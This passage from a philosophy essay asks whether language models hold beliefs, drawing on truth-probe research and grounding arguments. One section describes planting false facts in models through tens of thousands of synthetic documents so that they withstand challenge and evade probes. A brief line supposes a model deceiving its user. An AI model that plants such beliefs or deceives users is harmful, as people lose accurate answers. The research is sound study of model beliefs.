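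Attributing beliefs to a model could successfully predict its behaviour even if the model were a more modest version of Block's machine. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief, and their experiments cover only one-off decisions. The hidden number *z* is a tool the observer uses to predict the model's answers. It would work equally well if the model computed a degree of belief once and consulted it 16 times, or if 16 separate habits happened to respond to the patient's age and blood pressure in similar ways. Likewise, when a model writes "Madrid" on an envelope and in a quiz answer, both may draw on one stored piece of information or on two associations learned independently. To find out which, someone would have to change the source of one answer inside the network and see whether the other answer changed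 too.

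## Belief as a state inside the system

The result of such an experiment matters a great deal to representationalists. They hold that believing Madrid is the capital of Spain means having an inner state with that content and using it to draw conclusions and decide what to do. A single state that produces both the envelope and the quiz answer would be a candidate for the belief. If two separate habits produce them instead, a representationalist will say that nothing in the model is the belief, even if its answers are consistent.

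Jerry Fodor gave the view its best-known form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that thinking is operating on sentences in an inner code, much as a computer operates on strings of symbols. Philosophers often say that a believer has such a sentence in a "belief box". The same sentence in a "desire box" would lead the person to try to make it true. The boxes stand for two ways of using a sentence, not two places in the brain. So representationalists have to ask whether any state of a language model means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and whether the model uses that state as a believer would. Block's lookup machine doesn't use any state that way, because each of its lines about Madrid is a separate entry, and changing one leaves the others unchanged.

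You don't need a separate inner sentence for everything you believe. Dennett pointed out that people believe zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, although hardly anyone has thought about it. Representationalists usually reply that we store some beliefs and can easily derive the rest. In a language model, the weights would hold the stored beliefs. The beliefs in use would be in the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes between reading a prompt and predicting the next token.

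### What makes a state about Madrid

Numbers in a network don't mean anything by themselves, so representationalists need an account of what gives a state its content. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein review the main accounts and argue that language models meet key conditions of each.

According to informational theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Under Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that *p* if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of *p* given the state is 1. Others require only that the state make *p* more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the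 rules or a description of the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that take only a network's activations as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

Carrying information is an easy requirement to meet, and on Dretske's definition it rules out error, because a state that carries the information that *p* cannot occur when *p* is false. Dretske therefore based a state's content on the information it had come to carry by the end of a learning period, so that the same state could later occur when that content was false.

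According to causal theories, what a state is about depends on what causes it. Fodor later proposed that a person's concept of a zebra is about zebras because zebras cause it. A mule with painted stripes may cause it too, but only because zebras do. Madrid affects a text-only model only through text about Madrid, and the dispute about grounding is partly about whether such an indirect link is enough.

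Fodor also required that a representation have effects. Othello-GPT might have stored only the moves, and the probe might have computed the board from them. To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the activations to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit. Goldstein and Levinstein cite 2025 research that traced such effects in a large commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found that the model combined separately stored facts to answer a question, and that the same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. If this also holds for Spanish and for facts about capitals, the model uses the same features to process "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid es la capital de España".

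On structural theories, a representation must share the structure of what it represents, as the distances on a map match distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick found in 2022 that GPT-3, which had only processed text, could learn from a few examples how names for reds correspond to numerical colour values and then give roughly correct values for names of blues. Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama 2's activations for place names were arranged much like the places themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone cannot determine what a representation represents, because different things can share a structure.

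Teleological theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured it because it helped toads to catch flies, so its function is to indicate such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to training, which keeps the weights that reduce a model's prediction errors. Mutations are random, unlike changes to weights, but they see no reason why that should matter, since both processes can give a state a function. But philosophers have long argued over whether the toad's state represents flies or just small dark things, because either would explain why selection favoured it. The same doubt arises about the model, because a state could reduce prediction errors by tracking either the city of Madrid or how people use the word "Madrid".

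A system can meet a condition from each theory without fully satisfying any of them. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, though language models meet them to a much higher degree. They also report less favourable results. Othello-GPT seems to choose its next move from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones, and researchers found that earlier models trained on "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". A person who had read that Madrid was the capital of Spain but couldn't name the capital of Spain would hardly be using the information as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust representations of the world but leave open whether models have beliefs, as they do with their evidence from games.

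### How to build a truth probe

A state inside a model could represent Madrid as the capital of Spain without the model believing it, just as a person can imagine this without believing it. Researchers have therefore looked for something in the activations that marks sentences as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that asking the model is no substitute, because it can answer a question about its beliefs in a way that suits its training without drawing on any internal record of them.

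A typical truth probe takes four steps to make:

1. The researcher writes many sentences that are known to be true or false, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Barcelona is the capital of Spain".
2. The researcher runs the model on each sentence and records the activations at one layer, that is, at one of the successive stages of the network's computation. They usually come from the last token, because only there can the network have combined information from the whole sentence. The result is a list **h** of several thousand numbers.
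3. An algorithm looks for a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* such that P(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)) is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones.
4. The researcher tests the probe on new sentences.

Suppose there were only two activations, with values (3, 1) for the Madrid sentence and (1, 3) for the Barcelona one. A probe with **w** = (1, −1) and *b* = 0 would give the sentences scores of 2 and −2, and so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and people call it a truth direction if true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

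The probe never receives the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to trying to tell from a scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about. But the algorithm in the third step finds whatever best separates the two groups of training sentences, which may not be whether they are true.

Early probes had this problem. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false and reported high accuracy. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negated sentences about common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included some other negated sentences.

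Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a direction on which the two received opposite verdicts. If *p*⁺ is the probe's probability for a statement and *p*⁻ its probability for the negation, their method minimises

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the probe for assigning one half to both, which would otherwise be an easy way to make the first term zero. The formula has no term for truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. They argue that too many other properties fit the formula. For example, most Westerners usually believe either a statement or its negation, but not both.

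Later work has made it clearer what goes wrong. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative facts at each layer of a network. From the fourth layer onwards, the probes were almost perfect on such facts. But on the negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 classified nearly all true sentences as false and nearly all false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers worked on negated sentences too. A plausible explanation is that the early layers register that "Madrid", "capital" and "Spain" belong together before the network has processed the "not", so a probe at that depth would be reading the association rather than the truth of the sentence.

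Another worry was that a probe could find a truth direction in almost any large collection of numbers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B random weights and training four kinds of probe on its activations. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the model's real weights, all four scored 1, so the probes did not create the distinction. The control doesn't show that the distinction is truth rather than association, because a network with random weights has learned neither.

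### Accurate, coherent, uniform, in use

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that a state should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy**: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, what the state marks as true should mostly be true.
- **Coherence**: the state should respect logic and meaning. It should not mark both a sentence and its negation as true, and it should treat two ways of saying the same thing alike.
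- **Uniformity**: the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- **Use**: the model should rely on the state in working out what to say, in the way that a believer relies on a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein give two reasons for requiring accuracy, even though false beliefs are beliefs too. First, much of the point of ascribing beliefs to a model is to explain its successes. Second, as Davidson held, an interpreter has to find a subject right about obvious things before it makes sense to find them wrong about others. The criterion therefore applies only to settled questions, and a model can be wrong about other questions and still meet it.

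A state can meet one criterion for belief and fail another. For example, suppose most people wrongly think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model has two states. State A marks a sentence as true whenever it mentions a country and its actual capital. State B marks a sentence as true whenever most people would agree with it.

| Sentence | Truth | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | true | true | true |
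| Madrid is not the capital of Spain | false | true | false |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | false | true |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia | true | false | false |

A researcher who tested only the affirmative sentences would find state A perfectly accurate. But on all four sentences it is right only half the time, and it is incoherent because it marks both sentences about Madrid as true. State B is also right half the time, but it is perfectly coherent. Azaria and Mitchell's method could have found a state like A, and Burns and colleagues' method could have found one like B.

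A third state could get all four sentences right and still fail on uniformity, if the direction that means "true" for capitals meant "false" for arithmetic. It could also fail on use, if it had no effect on anything the model says. To test for use, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the model's output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a user is about to go out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state.

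Marks and Tegmark carried out a simpler version of this test. They asked a model whether a statement was true, altered what they took to be its representation of the statement's truth, and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. This is good evidence that the state affects the model's judgments of truth, but a belief should also affect other behavior. A belief about the weather, for example, should affect travel plans and advice about umbrellas. Testing for these effects is harder because a model's behavior also depends on other factors, such as its goals. A model that is trying to deceive its user needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but uses them to choose false statements.

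Researchers disagree about how uniform truth directions are. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits Marks and Tegmark with showing that a truth direction generalises across distinct domains of fact. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the same work as weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. The two readings are compatible if a direction can generalise across subjects but not across grammatical forms. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes for logically more complex sentences worked better at later layers, so choosing the layer to suit the sentence might reveal more uniformity than probing at a fixed layer.

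Failing the uniformity requirement would be less damaging than failing the use requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that lets us find and measure the state. A person whose brain stored geography and arithmetic in different ways would still believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that seven is larger than two. It is much harder to see how a state the system never used could be a belief.

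### Forty thousand documents about a false fact

Researchers can try to give a model a new belief and see what else changes, instead of searching for beliefs it may already have. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. A language model then turned this into a large and varied set of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all written as if the fact were true. The researchers trained the model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, with a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the web pages and the marker, the model tended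 to bring up the fact when answering unrelated questions.

They compared this method, synthetic document finetuning, with two others. The first stated the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second edited the weights directly to replace one association, such as "350°F", with another.

To find out how deep a belief went, Slocum and colleagues tested generality, robustness and internal representation. For generality, they gave the model related tasks without asking about the fact itself. It had to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. In one test of robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense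 and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In a third, a second language model argued against it for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

Direct editing did badly on almost everything, often changing one consequence of a fact and leaving the rest unchanged. Prompting generalized well, but the model often abandoned the fact under pressure. Models trained on documents used the fact in their work and usually stood by it, sometimes trying to persuade the other model of its error. How well this training worked depended on how plausible the fact was to begin with.

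| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge, after training on documents | Could a special probe tell it from true facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No, in every case |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Not in 3 of 5 cases |
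| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens with instructions to look for contradictions. None of four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the planted facts. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on the planted figure of 450°F.

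The last column of the table comes from a stricter test than an ordinary truth probe. Slocum and colleagues first trained probes on general knowledge and applied them to the planted facts. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, these probes mostly classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. They then planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained new probes to separate true from false among these 60 facts, leaving out one fact each time and testing the probe on it. A planted falsehood passes this test if the single direction the probe learned from the other facts does not identify it as false.

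The ordinary probes gave similar results for facts that the model had only read in its prompt, although the model abandoned those facts under pressure. An ordinary probe may therefore be responding to what the current text treats as true, so its result is weak evidence of a lasting belief. Detection by the stricter probe does not prove disbelief either. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages, and they suspect that the probe partly relied on this difference.

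In most of the behavioural tests, another language model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues left out the answers it classed as ambiguous. The figures for recent events overstate how well the method works, because the true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and even the untrained model often rated the false version as more plausible.

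These results partly answer the question about two habits. A request for oven code does not resemble a news article about baking, yet the training carried over, and it would be odd if it had instilled a separate habit for every such task. But Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was an important reason why the claims generalised so well, and a sceptic could say that varied documents instil varied habits. The inverse cube law partly supports the sceptic. A model trained on it used the law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so no single state governed all the model's answers about gravity. The more plausible claims come much closer to what representationalists look for, and because they are also false and withstand argument, they are natural candidates for delusions.

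### Putting the fact in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues' method requires separate training for each new fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated about ten thousand false facts and wrote documents about each, as Slocum and colleagues had done, but began every document with a tagged statement of its fact. This was meant to teach the model, usually Qwen3-8B, that whatever appears in the tags is true. They tested it on facts it had not seen in training.

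An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and neither its answer nor its written reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. A model that writes "according to the facts provided" is reporting what it was told. By this measure, the original model believed 9% of the new facts on simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When given the tagged claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the trained model calculated the company's age from that date and wrote that it "remembered" the founding.

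The model's answers were less stable under push-back. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether a claim was accurate, told it that reliable sources contradicted its answer, and then told it to correct itself. The model sometimes held firm, and twice insisted that Netflix was founded in 1998 (it was 1997). But overall it held firm less often than models trained on a single fact, and it did especially badly on blatant falsehoods and events after the end of its training data. For recent events, this reverses Slocum and colleagues' result. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no other information about these events, so it attributes the fact to the prompt. When a fact doesn't come from a prompt, the same lack of information seems to make it easy to plant in the weights.

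Sutradhar and Roger then used rewards to train the model not to mention the tags. Its scores rose, in some tests to the level of models trained on a single fact, but they warn that it may only have learned not to mention its source. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model without this extra training, about 90% of answers to simple questions followed the false facts, but no more than 20% did so without citing the prompt, so most of the apparent belief was compliance.

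The researchers also looked at the model's internal processing using the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to produce. When the original model processed a false fact, the lens often showed words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, these words appeared no more often than they did for true facts. This suggests that the trained model was not internally representing the fact as false while answering as if it were true. If so, its internal state resembled acceptance, yet the model still gave way too easily when a user objected. People also change their minds under pressure, but a belief that gives way to "are you sure?", without any new evidence, has only a weak influence on behaviour.

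### Whether a text predictor can believe anything about Spain

One argument would make all of these experiments beside the point. It grants that a language model has rich inner states, but claims that they can only be about text:

- Training rewarded the model only for predicting text.
- A system's inner states can represent only what its training rewarded it for getting right.
- Therefore the model's states represent only text.
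- A belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain has to represent a city and a country.
- Therefore the model has no such belief. At most, it believes that certain words tend to follow certain others.

Post-training makes the first premise false of most models that people use, but this doesn't do much to answer the argument, since a correct answer is still a piece of text. The second premise is the weak one, and it involves the same mistake as the redescription fallacy. Herrmann and Levinstein object that representing the world can be a good way to predict text. Suppose a travel diary reads "We left Madrid after breakfast and drove to Valencia, arriving in time for". A model that represents the distance between the two cities is better placed to predict "lunch" than one that represents only which words often occur together.

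This shows only that a predictor *could* come to represent the world. Whether one does depends on its internal workings. Nanda and colleagues, whose study Goldstein and Levinstein describe, trained a small network on a type of addition in which numbers wrap around, as the hours do on a clock. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it developed a general method that in effect places the numbers on a circle and adds them there, and it then got the new sums right. An objective therefore cannot by itself determine what a system represents, since the network's representations changed while its objective stayed the same.

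Othello-GPT supports the same conclusion. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When Li and colleagues left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, the model still predicted legal moves in those games as well as it did in the others. It had learned to represent the board, although it was trained only to predict strings such as "F5 D6 C3".

The position on an Othello board follows entirely from the list of moves, so a model's representation of the board could be just a useful summary of the text. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the rules of Othello amount to a kind of grammar, and that modelling them may not be enough for a model of the physical world. The outputs of ordinary probes also changed when a prompt stated a false fact, as they would if the probed state tracked what a text treats as true. But a model predicts text better if it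 distinguishes what an author claims from what is so, and a model that could track only what texts say would have no use for that distinction. For example, a character in a well-researched novel who believes that Barcelona is the capital of Spain will send a letter for the Spanish government there, and the letter will come back unopened.

The argument from prediction fails as it stands because its second premise is false, but it still leaves a doubt about whether a model's internal states refer to things in the world. A model could have an internal map that puts "Madrid" at the centre of "Spain", and could use that map in everything it writes. The training objective doesn't prevent this from being a map of the country, but the map's shape alone doesn't make it one, because a pattern in what people write about Spain could have the same shape.

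## Whether belief requires sensory experience

Many people think that such a map could only be a map of Spain if the model had some contact with Spain, and that a system fed on text has never had any. Their argument runs as follows:

- A belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain has to be about Madrid and Spain.
- Nothing in a system is about Madrid unless the system has contact with the world.
- Contact with the world requires senses.
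- A model trained only on text has no senses.
- Therefore such a model does not believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

Almost everyone agrees that a belief about Madrid has to be about Madrid. Confusion arises because critics of language models use the words "contact" and "senses" to mean several different things.

### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. If somebody asks for the capital of Spain, he passes out the characters for Madrid without knowing that he has named a city. Searle concludes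 that a computer doesn't understand Chinese merely by running a program, because it too only manipulates shapes according to rules. The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand. He answers that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors and still not understand Chinese.

The Chinese room gives no reason to think that senses would help, though people often cite it in support of the grounding argument. Searle considers a robot whose camera sends signals to the room and whose limbs move according to the characters that come out. Inside the room, he would just have more characters to process, and he wouldn't know that any of them came from a camera. In his view, understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, which a camera doesn't supply.

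Stevan Harnad thought that senses would help give symbols meaning. In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), he asks us to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad's solution is to connect some symbols to things through the senses. A system that can pick out horses and stripes by sight can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". He therefore requires a sensory connection only for a basic stock of symbols, and the others can get their meaning from words.

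Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that they define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or pixels, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, are on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks A and A asks how to fend it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears and sticks are.

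As a prediction about systems trained on text, the bear example has held up poorly. Current chat systems give sensible advice about bears and sticks, though they were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, including a lot about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice doesn't prove understanding. But then the example no longer shows that anything is missing, and their argument depends entirely on their definition of meaning.

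Shanahan argued in 2022 that a system has beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. A person can check an answer about Rwanda by looking at a map, asking a geographer or going there, but a language model by itself can do none of these.

### Experience, contact and action

These critics run together at least three demands. One is felt sensory experience, such as what it is like to see a street in Madrid. Another is causal contact, meaning that Madrid itself makes some difference to the system's states. The last is bodily action, such as walking down the street and finding it blocked. The demands come apart in ordinary cases:

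| | Felt sensory experience | Causal contact with Madrid | Bodily action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Norwegian who has only read about Madrid | Yes, but none of Madrid | Through text | Yes, but none in Madrid |
| A webcam on a square in Madrid | No | Through light | No |
| A text-only language model | None that anyone has shown | Through text | No |
| A delivery robot in Madrid | None that anyone has shown | Through sensors | Yes |

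Direct contact with a city is neither necessary nor sufficient for having beliefs about it. A Norwegian who has never been to Madrid believes that it is the capital of Spain, while a webcam filming Madrid believes nothing. A defender of the grounding argument therefore has to say that the Norwegian's experience of *other* things makes the difference. Harnad can say this, because someone who has seen streets and buildings has a grounded idea of a city and can put together a description of Madrid from it.

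Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines roughly the claim that a believer must have had some senses at some time. He finds three elements in our notion of sensing: input from outside, rich experience, and picture-like representation. Ordinary seeing involves all three, but mental images need no outside input, and unconscious perception involves no experience. He counts any one of the three elements as sensing, which makes his opponents' claim as easy as possible to defend. But text is input from outside, so by this definition a text-only model has a sense, and the premise that it has none is false.

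### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers argues that thought is possible without any senses. He describes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. A medieval precursor is Avicenna's floating man, whom God creates fully grown in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they do not touch. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, since he could see if somebody uncovered his eyes. Aristotle and Aquinas thought that humans could not think without the senses, but they made an exception for angels.

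Chalmers finds it conceivable that a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has no senses, could judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He takes what is conceivable to be possible unless something defeats the inference. The inference could fail if every concept were partly made of sensory material, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". He thinks the psychological evidence supports a sensory basis for some human concepts but strongly favours a non-sensory basis for mathematical ones. The inference could also fail if all thought consisted partly in relations to one's surroundings. He finds this view convincing for some thoughts, such as those about water, but not for arithmetic.

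This argument is about what is possible in principle. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop thought. He also admits that science might find some hidden essence of thinking that involves the senses. Still, anyone who says that thought requires senses, whatever the thinker is made of, needs to explain why the arithmetician is impossible. Even if humans need senses to think, that doesn't show that every thinker does.

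The example of the pure thinker gives weaker support to the idea that a being without senses could have beliefs about Spain. A pure thinker could think that something causes its thoughts, or that certain quantities obey certain laws, but Chalmers doubts that it could fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud". It also couldn't think about Barack Obama as such, because nothing connects it to him. By the same reasoning, it couldn't believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain. At best, it could think of a city that fits some abstract description.

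Chalmers therefore adds language to make a "pure thinker/talker" that receives and produces text but has no other link to the world. He thinks that after enough sentences about Obama, it could use the name and think about him, much as newspaper readers do. It would still have only a partial understanding of "red". So most beliefs such a system might have about cities, presidents and rivers depend on whether text can provide contact with the world.

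### Borrowing a name

Long before there were language models, philosophers had reasons to think that a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of uses passed from speaker to speaker. Somebody can therefore refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he was a physicist, which is true of thousands of people. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about kinds of things in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" referred to elms because other people in his community could. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. "Water" refers to H₂O when we use it and to XYZ when our twins do, even if nothing in our heads differs.

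Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until an unreliable website tells her that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. The proof was Gödel's, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though she has never met him and her only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may be in Lucy's position. Its inputs are strings of text whose histories may be enough to connect its words to the world. If so, the octopus was in contact with bears through the islanders.

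Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this leaves out Kripke's requirement that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very lightweight, since most people could not describe it, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it.

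Having a borrowed name also falls far short of having a belief. A parrot that learned "Madrid" from its owner may produce a word whose history links it to the city, but the parrot has no view about where the Spanish government sits. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* makes the related objection that inherited reference explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses but leaves something underdescribed.

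Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), look for the connection in the model's internal states, which are vectors (lists of numbers). They distinguish five things researchers call grounding. Words can be tied to the things they stand for, to perception and movement, to other words, to what speakers have agreed in conversation, or to a store of knowledge such as a database. Mollo and Millière consider the first, referential grounding, central, and think some models trained only on language can achieve it through their causal history. Post-training on human feedback matters a good deal because it can reward an answer for fitting the facts. If raters mark down "Barcelona" because the capital of Spain is Madrid, training favours internal states that keep track of the capital.

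But the raters may be mistaken, and then the same process favours states that track what raters think. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object that models without such feedback also produce text that seems meaningful. Mollo and Millière accept that some models can achieve grounding without feedback, though only in limited domains. They also decline to say whether a grounded model understands anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks what the grounding is then worth. Grounding matters for belief because it would remove the objection that a model's states cannot be about Madrid, though it would leave open whether the model uses those states as beliefs.

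### Whether words need an intention behind them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument, that models' outputs are meaningless because no intentions lie behind them, would undercut much of this. They require only an implicit intention, so a speaker need not deliberately decide to follow the rules of English. In their example of the bat in the window, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If the animal concept leads her to speak, that is enough for her to intend the animal. Even if everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat, we judge that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what she said.

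Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit intentions. The software that prepares text for a model splits it into tokens according to frequency, so a token need not be a unit of meaning. It assigns "bat" the same code whether the word refers to the animal or the sports equipment. The same sort of network can process proteins or brain scans, and they doubt that anything inside the network marks its data as language.

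The point about the code holds only for the network's input. As the network processes the sentence, it combines the code for each token with information from the surrounding tokens. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain that, during training, the activations for "racket" near "serve" and "tennis" diverge from those near "din" and "banging" because separating them improves prediction. They cite strong evidence that models do encode such differences in sense. If a model writes "bat" because of its activations for the animal, it comes surprisingly close to satisfying Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own description of an implicit intention.

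Stone and Stojnić do not rely on this, because they deny that meaning needs intentions even in people. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". Her statement is false, and would lose her a point in a quiz, even though she never intended to use the word "rats". Similarly, a doctor may mean to remind his child about a school test but accidentally text the nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse then tests a patient, she can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

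On their account, which word a person produces depends on which item the speech process selected and on that item's history back to the word's coining. The word then carries its ordinary meaning automatically. A model's outputs also count as words, because the model selects items it acquired from human text. They compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though the program has no intention to follow the rules. Marks that the wind leaves in sand do not count as words, because nothing selected a word.

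Pronouns look harder, since "she" could refer to anyone female. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the speaker's intention decides whom it refers to. Stone and Stojnić reply with a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her", although Thatcher is an obvious and sensible candidate. If recognising the speaker's intention were all that mattered, listeners would choose Thatcher. So rules of the language appear to connect the pronoun to the person named in the matching position in the first clause.

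Stone and Stojnić's account is more convincing for single words. It explains the slip about rats, which is hard to explain on a view based on intentions, and it can also explain Sita's case, because she selected the word for the animal. But they call meaning a low bar and insist that meeting it requires no mental states. If they are right, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence when a chatbot produces it, but we can't infer from this whether the chatbot believes it.

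### A name that nobody had used before

Some researchers regard language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald examine a version of this view that they call bibliotechnism, which includes the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the original did. Models also write new sentences, but these can get their meaning from human text too. For example, a program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name from its data to produce "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because both the name and the sentence structure come from human text.

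A newly coined name cannot get its reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although no text in the training data used it for him. In another version of the task, the model draws a picture with typed characters and names its parts, so the things named are also new.

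Somebody's intentions might still explain the reference, and Lederman and Mahowald consider whose:

- **The raters who gave feedback.** Models without such feedback could probably do the task as well.
- **The developers.** One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
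- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and "Marion Starlight" would seem to refer just as well.
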